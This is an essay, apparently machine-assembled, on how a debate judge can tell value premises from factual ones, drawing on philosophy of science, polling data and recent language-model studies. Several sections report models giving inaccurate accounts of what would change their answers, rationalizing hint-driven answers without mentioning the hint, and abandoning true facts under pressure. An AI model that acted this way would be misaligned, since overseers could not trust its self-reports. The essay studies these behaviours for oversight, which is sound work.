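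Flew had in mind the claim that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of throat cancer, the father is frantic to help, but God shows no obvious sign of concern. Believers may reply that God's love isn't merely human, or that it is inscrutable. Flew asked what such a love would guarantee us against. He reasoned that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so people who would let nothing count against a statement haven't asserted anything. His argument applied only to people who mean such sentences as assertions. R. M. Hare replied that religious sentences express something more like an attitude.

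Flew ended by asking what would have to happen to constitute a disproof "for you". The believer has to answer that question, although a logician can work out what a theory forbids without meeting anyone who believes it. Two people may profess faith in a loving God in the same words, yet one may lose that faith when a child dies and the other may keep it whatever happens. Flew also wanted an event that would entitle people to give up the belief, not merely tempt them to. This distinction matters for AI models, which sometimes give up a claim when nobody has offered evidence against it.

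### From the premise to the conclusion

The debater's argument links the trial's result to the claim about time spent with other people, and links that claim to the bar. Unlike the figure for app sales, the trial's result does test the claim. But the debater had other reasons for wanting the bar, so refuting the claim did not change the conclusion.

The reversal test checks the second link. The judge supposes that the named observation went against the claim and considers whether the speaker's conclusion would change. A debater who would still want the bar has offered a real test, but of a claim that their case doesn't depend on.

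An honest speaker can fail this test, since people often have several reasons for a policy. Imagine a legislator who gives points to three worries about AI companions: 30 for lost time with friends, 25 for emotional dependence and 20 for the secrets that users hand over to a company. She will vote for the ban if the total is above 40. The total is 75, and it would still be 45 if a trial removed the worry about lost time. Removing any one worry would not change her vote, but removing any two would, so each worry contributes to her decision.

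The judge should therefore reverse the factual premises together as well as one at a time. If the legislator gave up all three worries and still wanted the bar, her vote would depend on something she hadn't mentioned. The judge can ask her whether it is another fact or a view about what friendship ought to be.

A conclusion can change with the evidence and still rest partly on a value premise. A voter who opposes the minimum-wage raise only because of the jobs forecast passes the reversal test, but her conclusion still depends on how she weighs jobs against pay.

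### The death penalty without deterrence

Pollsters have put a version of the reversal test to supporters of the death penalty, who often say that it deters murder. Whether it does is an empirical question. In the 1970s the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States between 1933 and 1969 had prevented eight homicides, but a panel appointed by the National Academy of Sciences strongly criticised his work. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, Radelet and Akers (1996) surveyed the current and former presidents of three American scholarly associations in criminology and law. About 84% of the 67 who replied thought that the death penalty doesn't lower the murder rate, compared with 41% of the public in 1991. Radelet and Akers also point out that no study could establish what murderers deserve.

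Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of Northern California. Of these, 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most knew little about the facts. They indicated that their attitude would stay the same even if they were wrong about deterrence, and they tended to endorse every reason that fitted their attitude. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude didn't come from reasoned beliefs and might be an emotional reflection of people's ideological self-image.

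National Gallup polls gave a different impression. In 1991, 76% of Americans supported the death penalty. When Gallup asked supporters to suppose that new evidence showed the penalty did not deter murder, support fell to 52%. In 1986, support fell from 70% to 51% on a similar question. Radelet and Akers take these results to show that belief in deterrence is a major reason for public support.

The 1991 figures partly support both readings. Since 52 is about 68% of 76, roughly two supporters in three would have kept their view without deterrence, and one in three would have given it up. People in both groups might have given deterrence as their reason, so a judge can't tell whether it matters to a speaker's conclusion by studying the sentence "the death penalty deters murder".

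Asking speakers whether they accept a reason also reveals little about whether their conclusion depends on it. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, 82% of supporters and only 3.1% of opponents agreed that capital punishment is needed to show criminals that "we really mean business" about crime. Radelet and Akers treat this gap as further evidence that support rests on deterrence, but it would also appear if people simply endorsed every reason on their own side. The reversal question is more informative because people have to say what they would conclude without the reason.

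An unstated assumption can matter just as much. In the same 1991 poll, support fell to 53% when the alternative was life imprisonment without parole, almost the same drop as for deterrence. Radelet and Akers say many people wrongly believe that murderers who escape execution will be free after a short sentence. A judge who reversed only the premises that supporters named would probably miss this belief.

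All these figures depend on people's predictions of how they would react. Gallup didn't show respondents new evidence and poll them again, and some may have misjudged how readily they would change their minds. A judge also can't assume that AI models behave like the people in these surveys. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested ten language models for motivated reasoning, which includes reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. Without instructions to play a particular kind of person, the models didn't appear to reproduce the human pattern.

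### Asking a model what would change its answer

A judge could put Flew's question to an AI debater and take its word for the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested whether models can answer much easier questions of this kind. They gave seven models three prediction tasks:

- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
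- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given their age and education
- whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask a model about all of them and find exactly where its answer switched. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its prediction would change. To check, they gave it the altered case in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier answers.

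When the models could make any change they liked, they nearly always chose one that switched their answer, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to alter a house so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, which had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Its changes in the house-price task always worked, but they overshot the point where its answer switched by an average of 42% of the full range.

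Such an answer is true but almost useless to someone who wants to know where the model draws the line. A debater could similarly promise to withdraw its premise if every companion user in the country had a dozen close friends. It might well keep the promise, but nobody expects that result, and a much weaker one might be enough to change its conclusion.

Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. The models' changes were now often too small. On the income task, the share that altered the prediction fell from 97% to 36%, averaged across the models, and was around 40% for o3. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest effective change in only about 15% of cases. A judge who relied on one of these answers would usually be wrong about what would change the model's prediction.

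The researchers ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that the models' answers varied too much to have a stable switching point. When the researchers put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, 91.4% of its failed changes failed every time. The second was that the models were bad at judging which of two changes was smaller. That could explain some of the weaker models' mistakes, but o3 picked the nearest of four options in all 1,000 trials of a separate test.

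More likely, the models weren't trying to predict their own behavior. The researchers read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning, and none addressed what the model itself would answer. The samples read as though some other system were making the predictions. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

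Later studies are more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and short passages so that their own classification of the text would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The largest models succeeded 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. The edits were mostly modest, but the study didn't compare them with the smallest edits that would have worked.

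Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to first identify the words behind their answer, then change only those. These edits were closer to the reasons people had marked in the text, but overall they changed the models' answers less often. A debater that gives a persuasive account of its reasons may therefore be no better at saying what would change its conclusion.

Training can help. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether their answer would change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as a hint about the right answer. The training examples described each model's behaviour before training. That behaviour shifted somewhat during training, and the models' explanations matched their new behaviour better than the old behaviour in the examples. A debate developer could try something similar, although training the debater to win might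 counteract this.

The reasoning a model writes down can also leave out what produced its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. The premises in such a justification may be true and relevant, yet the model might have reached the same answer without them.

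### Running the test on a fresh copy

Someone can change the evidence a model is given and check whether its conclusion changes, whereas a pollster can only ask people what they would think if the evidence were different. The debater is a poor subject for this test because its training rewards winning and it has already committed to an answer, both of which push it to keep defending the bar whatever the trial finds. A fresh copy of the same model is a better subject, provided it has no side to defend and hasn't seen the debate or the debater's earlier answer.

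The judge, or whoever runs the debate, could carry out the reversal test like this:

1. Write two briefs on whether to bar adults from using companions. Make them identical except that in one the trial finds a loss of three hours a week with other people, and in the other it finds no difference.
2. Give each brief to many fresh copies, varying the wording and the order of the options, and count how many recommend the bar.
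3. Repeat this with two briefs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether app sales rose or fell.
4. Compare the effect of the trial's result with the effect of the irrelevant detail.

Suppose 70 of 100 copies recommend the bar when the trial finds a loss of time, and 66 do when it finds no difference. Chance could easily produce a gap of four. If reversing the sales figure also changes the count by about four, nothing suggests that the trial affects the model's conclusion. If instead the count falls from 70 to 25 when the trial finds no difference, and hardly changes when the sales figure is reversed, the conclusion depends heavily on the claim about time.

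The copies have to be fresh because a model's earlier output influences its later answers. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, one Mistral model rewrote maths problems so that its answer would become a chosen number. It gave that number 86% of the time when the earlier conversation was still in its context, but never when it was given only the rewritten problem. Testing it in the original conversation would therefore have made it seem quite good at predicting its own behaviour.

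Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question, received advice and then answered again. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. In a reversal test, this effect could make a premise look irrelevant when the model was only repeating its earlier answer.

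A judge needs the comparison with an irrelevant detail because models also change their answers for no good reason. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed one model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs of morally ambiguous scenarios. Without the comparison, a judge might mistake such changes for a response to the trial.

The test shows how the model judges the question when it isn't trying to win. It can't show whether the debater would keep its promise, and the two briefs may leave out considerations that would matter to a better-informed judge. But it replaces the debater's prediction about itself with an observation of what the same model does.

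### Recognising contrary evidence and ignoring it

The judge needs to see the copy's conclusion, because a model may agree that evidence counts against its answer and then give the same answer again. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on puzzles about general rules with exceptions. For example, birds generally fly, so someone who hears that Pingu is a bird should conclude that Pingu flies, then drop that conclusion on learning that Pingu is a penguin. The puzzles used invented words so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds.

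The puzzles revealed one fact at a time. After each fact, the model said whether the conclusion held. In the puzzles about general rules, it then also said whether the new fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. Sadhu and colleagues looked at the turns on which a model had accepted the conclusion and the new fact defeated it. The table shows how two models did on those turns:

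| Model | Correctly called the fact weakening | Correctly changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.1% | 14.9% |

In everyday arguments, a person can reasonably accept that a fact weakens a conclusion and still think the conclusion is more likely than not. That response isn't reasonable here, because the old answer had become wrong under the rules of the puzzle.

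This failure isn't universal. GPT-5-mini almost never made the mistake in a second kind of puzzle, about properties that categories pass on to their members. In the puzzles about general rules, Qwen3-32B did 67 percentage points better with supporting facts than with contrary ones, but the gap fell to less than one point when it reasoned at length before answering. A judge using the reversal test should therefore let the copies reason at length before they answer.

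The order of the questions mattered too. When the question about the new fact's effect came before the question about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B correctly recognised only 26.4% of weakening facts, down from 97.0%. Most of the models tested this way also became worse at changing their conclusions. So it seems better to ask a copy first whether it supports the bar, and then how the trial affects the case for it.

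In a debate, a judge could mistake this failure for candour. If a debater is asked whether a trial that found no difference would count against its case, it can say yes and be right about the evidence. The judge may then credit it with taking a risk, even though the same model would still have recommended the bar after reading the trial.

### Changing an answer without evidence

A model that changes its conclusion may be responding to something other than evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to talk models out of five well-established facts: that two and two make four, the Earth is round, evolution is true, astronauts landed on the Moon and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. The models at first rejected the false alternatives, often in strong terms.

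The researchers then applied pressure without offering evidence against the facts. They told models that friends should trust each other, or that a system trained on text can't really know anything. They used a model's small concessions to demand larger ones, and criticised how it argued instead of answering its arguments. Every model eventually gave way, either by endorsing a false statement or by declining to say whether it was true. The older models typically lasted three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model said that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk.

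Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but later gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything at all. They admitted that they couldn't fully justify their own reasoning, then gave up a particular fact. The second step doesn't follow from the first, because a person who can't answer a philosophical sceptic can still be sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

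These results show that the models can give way, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as having given way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment even once. They didn't run the same conversations with people, and they left out moral and political claims, which are closer to what a debater in the companions case would defend.

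Even so, one such case shows that a change of answer isn't always a response to evidence. In Flew's terms, these models were tempted to give up their claims but not entitled to. If a judge tells a copy that a trial has refuted its view and that any reasonable adviser would now reconsider, the copy may drop the bar because of the remark about reasonable advisers. The reversal test would then wrongly indicate that the conclusion depends on the premise.

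*SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, on questions such as whether the United States should continue fracking. One experiment varied the evidence in the prompt separately from wording that presupposed an answer. With a reasoning prompt designed to reduce sycophancy, the model agreed more when it received supporting evidence and less when it received contrary evidence, across the different kinds of leading wording.

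A judge can use this design by adding another pair of briefs to the reversal test. Both would include the same trial result, but one would also include the remark that the reader surely can't support a bar any longer. If that remark changes the copies' conclusions as much as the trial result does, the judge can learn little about the evidence from their change of mind.

Shuffling the options would not be enough to test a copy, because its verdicts could stay the same in any order and still follow the framing of whoever wrote the brief. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, further training cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%. But on a separate set of requests for personal advice, the trained model accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up slightly from 5.2% before the training.

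## The view that no such question can separate facts from values

Sceptics doubt that the question "what would prove you wrong?" can separate facts from values, no matter how strict a judge makes it, such as by adding the link, reach and collection checks and the reversal test. Some outlooks fail the question even though nobody could reason without them, and some claims pass every check but still contain a value judgment.

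### Outlooks that everyone needs and nobody can test

When Flew asked believers what would disprove the love of God, the philosopher R. M. Hare conceded that Flew's argument succeeded on its own terms, but questioned how much that showed. *Reply to Flew* describes a madman who believes that all dons, the teachers at Oxford, want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, and he puts their kindness down to cunning. No behaviour by a don would count against his belief, so by Flew's test he has asserted nothing. But there is clearly an important difference between him and people who feel safe around dons.

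Hare called such an outlook a "blik" and argued that sane people have bliks too. He trusted the steering of his car, which had never failed, though no number of safe journeys and bench tests could rule out its failing tomorrow. Someone with the opposite blik about steel could read the same test results and refuse to get into a car. Hare credited David Hume with the point that observation can't settle such differences, and added that people use their bliks to decide what counts as an explanation. A person who believed everything happens by pure chance would contradict no observation, but couldn't predict or plan anything.

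The jobs forecast in the minimum-wage argument relies on an outlook like this. An economist who uses past wage rises to predict the effect of the next one assumes that the future will broadly resemble the past. She has no good answer if an opponent asks what would prove that assumption wrong, because after a failed forecast she would only look for a different regularity. A judge who treated the assumption as a disguised value judgment would have to reject every forecast in the debate, including the opponent's.

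Hare's defence may protect too many claims. Law (2023), in *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, reports John Hick's objection that Hare gives no grounds for calling one blik sane and another insane. If there is good evidence that the dons are harmless, then evidence bears on the madman's belief and it isn't a blik. Without such evidence, Hare can't call the belief insane. A debater could exploit the same gap by calling any awkward premise an outlook and refusing to defend it.

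The theologian Basil Mitchell suggested a way to tell the cases apart in *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971). He imagined a resistance fighter in an occupied country who meets a stranger, comes to trust him completely, and keeps trusting him even when the stranger appears in police uniform and hands patriots over to the enemy. The fighter won't say what would change his mind, but he admits that the arrests count against the stranger, and he bases his trust on the impression the stranger made when they met. The madman admits no contrary evidence and has no such basis for his belief. So a judge who can't get a disconfirming condition from a debater can still ask whether anything counts against the premise and why the debater came to believe it.

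Law adds that a stubborn speaker may still be making a claim. Some Young Earth creationists will never give up the belief that the universe is about 6,000 years old, but Antarctic ice cores recording more than 100,000 years of seasons still contradict it.

### Claims that pass every check

The sceptics' case is stronger for claims that researchers do test. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it meets two conditions. It must be an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables must presuppose a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for the person concerned.)

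"Divorce lowers well-being" is a mixed claim. Zamalijeva and Kairys tested a version of it on Europeans over 50, using eight waves of a large survey. They compared people who divorced, both before and after the divorce, with people who stayed married. They measured well-being with CASP-12, a questionnaire about control, autonomy, self-realisation and pleasure. Divorced people tended to score lower, though they may have been worse off before they divorced.

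Suppose a debater makes this claim and offers to withdraw it if the next wave of the survey shows that the scores of people who divorce fall no further than those of similar people who stay married. Both sides accept CASP-12 as a fair measure, so the prediction follows from the claim and an undisputed bridging premise. The survey is already under way, and its results will be published before the ruling. The debater's advice on divorce law depends on the result. The claim therefore passes the link, reach and collection checks and the reversal test.

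As with the invented Friendship Scale, the measure still contains a view about what makes a life go well. Alexandrova describes three such views among psychologists. Some equate well-being with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, others with satisfaction with one's life, and others with flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice limits what researchers can find. Those who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire can't find that a constant complainer's life is going well, and those who measure only feelings can't find that a tortured artist's life is, however firmly she endorses her life.

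The choice can also reverse a finding. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. From those results, a debater could truthfully say that high income raises well-being or that it doesn't, depending on which of the two they meant, and could name a live disconfirming condition for either claim. Later research disputed the finding about emotional well-being.

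Smaller decisions, such as when to measure outcomes, can have the same effect. Alexandrova cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on divorce research. Researchers who see divorce only as a loss will look for shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while those who see it as a transformation have a reason to study how people cope years later. A debater who proposes a six-month follow-up has therefore taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

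Evidence can also change values. Alexandrova observes that developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. If a judge asked them what would count against that view, they could sincerely name findings about orphans. Their answer would sound just like an answer about an empirical claim, although no finding alone would settle what is good for a child.

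Some single words cause a similar difficulty. Philosophers call a word "thick" if it describes and evaluates at once. Gost (2023) explains in *Representation-Affecting Claims* that a person who calls an act selfish means that someone put their own interests first, and usually condemns them for it. "Cruel" works this way too. Suppose a debater says that AI companions are cruel to lonely users, and offers to withdraw the claim if message logs show that the companions never plead with users who try to leave. Even if the logs showed that they do plead, two people who read them could disagree about whether the pleading is cruel.

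One could replace "cruel" with a plain description, such as "pleads with users who try to leave", and a separate judgment that this is wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that people can always separate description from judgment in such words. Someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty could memorise a list of cruel acts, but might not know whether to add an app's answering coldly for a day after its user returns. Recognising what the acts have in common may require understanding why people object to them. Other philosophers disagree. The judge in this debate can avoid the general question, because the pleading is the only conduct at issue and both sides can describe it.

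### How much evidence is enough

Accepting a claim can involve values even when every word in the claim is descriptive. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists never completely verify a hypothesis, so to accept one they must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is the argument from inductive risk, which Heather Douglas later developed.

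A short calculation shows how it works. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *b* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pb*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose that accepting the claim that AI companions reduce the time adults spend with other people would lead to a ban on the companions. One legislator thinks a needless ban would be three times as bad as failing to prevent a real loss, so she accepts the claim only if its probability is above 75%. Another thinks the failure would be three times as bad as a needless ban, so he accepts it at anything above 25%. If both put the probability at 60%, he accepts the claim and she doesn't, although they agree about all the evidence.

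*Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) describes Douglas's own example, research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in animals. Toxicologists must choose a level of statistical significance. If they choose a strict level, they will raise fewer of the false alarms that lead to needless regulation and costs for industry, but they will also miss more real effects, and more people will become ill. Douglas thinks they should weigh these harms when they set the level.

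The debater's promise to withdraw the claim about time if a twelve-month trial "finds no difference" depends on the same choice, which researchers can't make from the data alone. In the trial described earlier, with 175 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 hours a week, researchers using a 5% false-alarm rate report a difference if the gap between the groups exceeds about 2.1 hours. With a 1% rate, the gap must exceed about 2.8 hours. If the gap is 2.4 hours, the debater keeps the claim under the first rule and has to withdraw it under the second. The stricter rule also raises the chance of missing a real loss of three hours from 20% to about 41%.

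The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to the argument in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, and Gregor Betz has argued more recently that they can qualify their claims and spell out the uncertainty. Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that Rudner and Douglas have shown only that scientists can be wrong, which doesn't make social values a good guide to when evidence is sufficient. They also point out that a significance threshold helps researchers decide whether their data show an effect, while accepting a scientific theory depends on many kinds of evidence.

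In a debate, these replies help the debater more than they help whoever has to decide. The debater can drop the phrase "no difference" and report a gap of 2.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.5. That removes the choice of threshold from the premise, though Rudner would say the debater still had to accept the figures. The legislature can't just report the gap, because it must either enact the bar or not. A judge who has to declare one side right about the claim is in the same position, unless the rules allow a verdict such as "probably, but not by much".

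### Splitting the claim in two

A defender of the distinction between facts and values can apply the same remedy to mixed claims. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished estimating how far something meets a standard from endorsing the standard. Alexandrova turns this into a recipe for restating every mixed claim as a conditional that names its measure. The divorce claim becomes "If well-being is what CASP-12 measures, divorce lowers the well-being of Europeans over 50." Anyone can test this, whatever they think makes a life go well.

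Alexandrova rejects the recipe because somebody still has to choose the measure. She thinks researchers can't rely on the public's own view of well-being, because people disagree about it, and can't test every view, because philosophers and religious thinkers have proposed too many. She also thinks scientists shouldn't leave the choice to others, because decisions about value recur throughout a study and scientists have learned something about values from their work.

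Peters (2020) answers each point in *Values in science*. Researchers could adopt the view that most people hold, or report how many people hold it. They could choose a measure simply because nobody has yet studied a question with it, which requires no opinion about the good life. Philosophers and elected decision-makers could still consult scientists about values, and would be doing their job badly if they ignored what scientists had learned. Peters also argues that the conditional form prevents two dangers Alexandrova identifies, that scientists may not notice their own value judgments and that they may impose those judgments on people with good reason to reject them.

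Peters seems to have the stronger argument for a judge's purposes, because a judge needs to see which premises are value premises, not to remove values from the debate. After the split, the finding about CASP-12 scores can't support a change in divorce law on its own. The debater has to add that these scores are what divorce law should protect, and the opponent can then attack that premise directly.

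Alexandrova's objections still show where splitting gets difficult. A debater can present only the conditional that favours its case. Her second rule for mixed claims, that researchers should check whether a result holds under rival conceptions of well-being, partly addresses this problem. If divorce made people worse off on measures of feelings, life satisfaction and flourishing, the judge wouldn't need to choose among them. If the results differed, Alexandrova would have experts and the affected public deliberate about the measure. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which ran a national consultation between 2010 and 2012 before settling on a mixture of subjective and objective indicators. A judge can't run a consultation during a debate, but can ask whether a measure has been through one.

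The small decisions are harder to manage. The debater might need a conditional several pages long to state every assumption about follow-up, dropouts and comparison groups. The judge would have to concentrate on the assumptions that could reverse the result, and would need some expertise to identify them.

People may also disagree about whether a claim contains a value judgment. Gost calls this the identification problem, and notes that scientists sometimes have an interest in not acknowledging such judgments. He proposes looking at consequences instead, by asking whether a definition makes policymakers more likely to overlook somebody's legitimate and relevant interests. A judge can use this question without settling what a value judgment is. For instance, a trial that measures only hours spent with other people may leave out what companions do for housebound users who have nobody to see.

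### Sorting premises with language models

Some researchers have tried to use language models to separate facts from values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and premises from summaries of the interviews, and a third combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation, and supplied premises that speakers had left unstated. The analysis covers 1,943 conclusions.

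The models then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagreed. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it doesn't depend on another one. Evaluations accounted for about 11% of the root disagreements over existential risk and 7% of those over jobs, less than their share of the premises in both debates. Most of the other root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts. In the debate about AI and human relationships, evaluations made up 33% of all disagreements, compared with 26% of the premises, but that debate was small and the difference could have been due to chance.

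One comparison closely resembles the companions debate. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he valued and preferred real human interaction. The models classified every disagreement between them as evaluative. Huberman didn't challenge Kuyda's figures, so more data on users' moods wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

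Unstated premises would be a problem for any judge who sorts only what the debaters say. The speakers left about 43% of the evaluations unstated, compared with 9% of the factual premises. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people leave evaluations out because they consider them obvious.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But they answered questions about overall satisfaction, fabrication and omissions, not specifically about whether the labels were right. When the models identified the same disagreement, they agreed on its type in 83% to 87% of cases, depending on the debate. This agreement doesn't show that the models were correct, since they may all tend to mistake evaluations for facts.

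Some of the published labels suggest that the models mistake value judgments for factual claims. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI systems built to capture human intimacy as "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction", and the models labelled this premise factual. They gave the same label to the investor Ray Dalio's premise that automation is beneficial on average, even though the study defines evaluations to include statements that something is good or bad. The errors also affected the results, because the models then counted Harari's clash with Mark Zuckerberg over the "weapons" premise as a factual disagreement. These few examples don't give an error rate. But if the mistake is common, the study understates how much people disagree about values. The mistake would also help a debater who words value judgments as descriptions, which none of the podcast guests had been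 trained to do.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for the reasoning of AI systems, in which each claim must have a type before anyone tests it. The types include factual, causal, predictive, normative and policy claims, and each has its own standard of support. One worked example uses an argument about music lessons to separate association, intervention and prescription. Someone making such an argument might observe that children who take lessons get better marks, infer that the lessons raise marks, and conclude that schools should require them. A survey could establish the first step. The second needs evidence about what would happen if more children took lessons, and the third also needs a judgment about what else the children could do with the time.

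This would stop a debater from using evidence for one step as if it supported the next. Mixed claims are harder to record. "AI companions degrade human relationships" is causal in form but also normative, and the list has no type for a claim that is both. Whoever writes the record could split the claim first. One of the recommended questions, about exactly what someone is claiming and which terms fix its meaning, would help. But the writer would still have to notice that "degrade" needs splitting, which the models that labelled Harari's premise did not do.

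Chang and Chang also separate judging how well a claim is supported from having the authority to act on it. A system that receives a well-supported claim may still hold back or refer the matter to a person. A judge could also report that good evidence supports a causal claim about companions and let the legislature decide what to do about it. The proposal relies on language models for much of the work of classifying claims by type, and Chang and Chang accept that someone must measure how reliably the models do this. They present a design but have not yet tested its performance.

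## What a failed check shows about the premise

The debater in the companions case names a test that nobody could run, because it requires creating an identical society. On the permissive view, this doesn't show that "AI companions degrade human relationships" is a value judgment, even if we'd expect a debater with a real finding to name a real test. Ayer's mountains on the far side of the moon show that a claim can be empirical even when nobody is able to check it. People who require the observation to follow from the claim have more reason to call it a value judgment, at least when no observation follows. The sceptics wouldn't do so even then, because Hare's trust in his steering also fails the check and isn't a value judgment.

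A disconfirming condition that tests nothing is evidence of a value premise. The strength of that evidence depends on which check failed and what else could explain the failure.

### Why an honest debater might fail

A debater defending a value premise can't name a live disconfirming condition, but a debater who has made no value judgment may also be unable to name one.

The question may be factual but one that nobody can answer yet, like Weinberg's question about mice and low doses of radiation. The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, is also factual, but no observation available this year would settle it.

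The debater may also have made a testable claim and chosen a bad test, which models do even without an opponent. When Reber and colleagues grouped similar questions from their basketball forecasts, only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual points of disagreement, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels. Asking the models for more specific questions didn't increase the overlap, so the models were predicting the wrong disagreements as well as wording them vaguely. Most of the models were small and the task was forecasting, but larger models also find it hard to choose informative questions. The best model that Dai and colleagues tested scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

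Finally, the claim may be conceptual or mathematical. No observation could disconfirm a correct count of the primes below a million. "A chatbot can't be a friend, because friends care about each other" rests partly on what "friend" means. Such premises are easy to miss. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, nearly as high a share as for evaluations.

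A definition can also contain a value judgment. To check whether it does, the judge can ask both sides to describe what the chatbot does without using the word "friend". If they then agree about everything, including what the law should do, they disagreed only about the word. If one side still wants the law to favour human company, its definition expressed a view about what is worth protecting.

### Which failures count for more

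A failed reach or collection check is weak evidence of a value premise, because factual claims often fail these checks too. Suppose that 30% of the premises debaters call empirical are value premises, and that the reach check fails for 80% of those and 60% of the factual claims. A failure then raises the chance that a premise is a value premise only from 30% to 36%. The collection check can be even less informative, because a claim about time spent with friends can fail it one day and pass the next if a sponsor comes forward.

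A failed link check means more if the debater can't repair it, so the judge should first give the debater another chance, and perhaps some help. Reber and colleagues found the real points of disagreement by having a model forecast the same game nine times and comparing the forecasts in pairs. Five forecasts were enough to find 61% of the distinct questions that all nine produced. Whoever runs a debate could similarly have several fresh copies of the debater argue for the bar and look for factual questions they disagree on.

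If nobody can find an observation connected to the premise after several attempts, the premise is less likely to be a hard factual question. People who disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 can still describe what they would expect to see in 2100. Debaters are more likely to have nothing to describe when they are defending a value premise or a conceptual claim.

The strongest evidence that a premise is about value comes from reversing every factual premise. The judge can suppose that companion users see their friends as often as anyone else, confide in them as much and are no lonelier, and that the friends have noticed no change. A debater who still says that companions degrade relationships, and still wants the bar, isn't relying on any of those facts. The debater could still be relying on an unstated fact, and reversing the facts wouldn't affect a mathematical claim either,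 so the judge needs to rule out both before concluding that the premise is about value.

### Combining two failures

An invented calculation shows how much the judge can learn from two failures together. It leaves out conceptual claims and assumes that the judge has already split mixed claims, such as those that use "degrade," into their parts.

Suppose debaters have called 1,000 premises empirical, of which 300 are value premises and 700 are factual. A judge runs a check that 80% of the value premises and 25% of the factual ones fail. Of the 415 premises that fail, 240 are value premises and 175 are factual, so a premise that fails has about a 58% chance of being a value premise.

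The judge then applies the reversal test to those 415 premises. Suppose the test leaves the conclusion unchanged for 90% of the value premises and 20% of the factual claims. If the two tests err independently, 216 value premises and 35 factual claims fail both, and the chance that a premise failing both is a value premise rises to 216 in 251, or about 86%.

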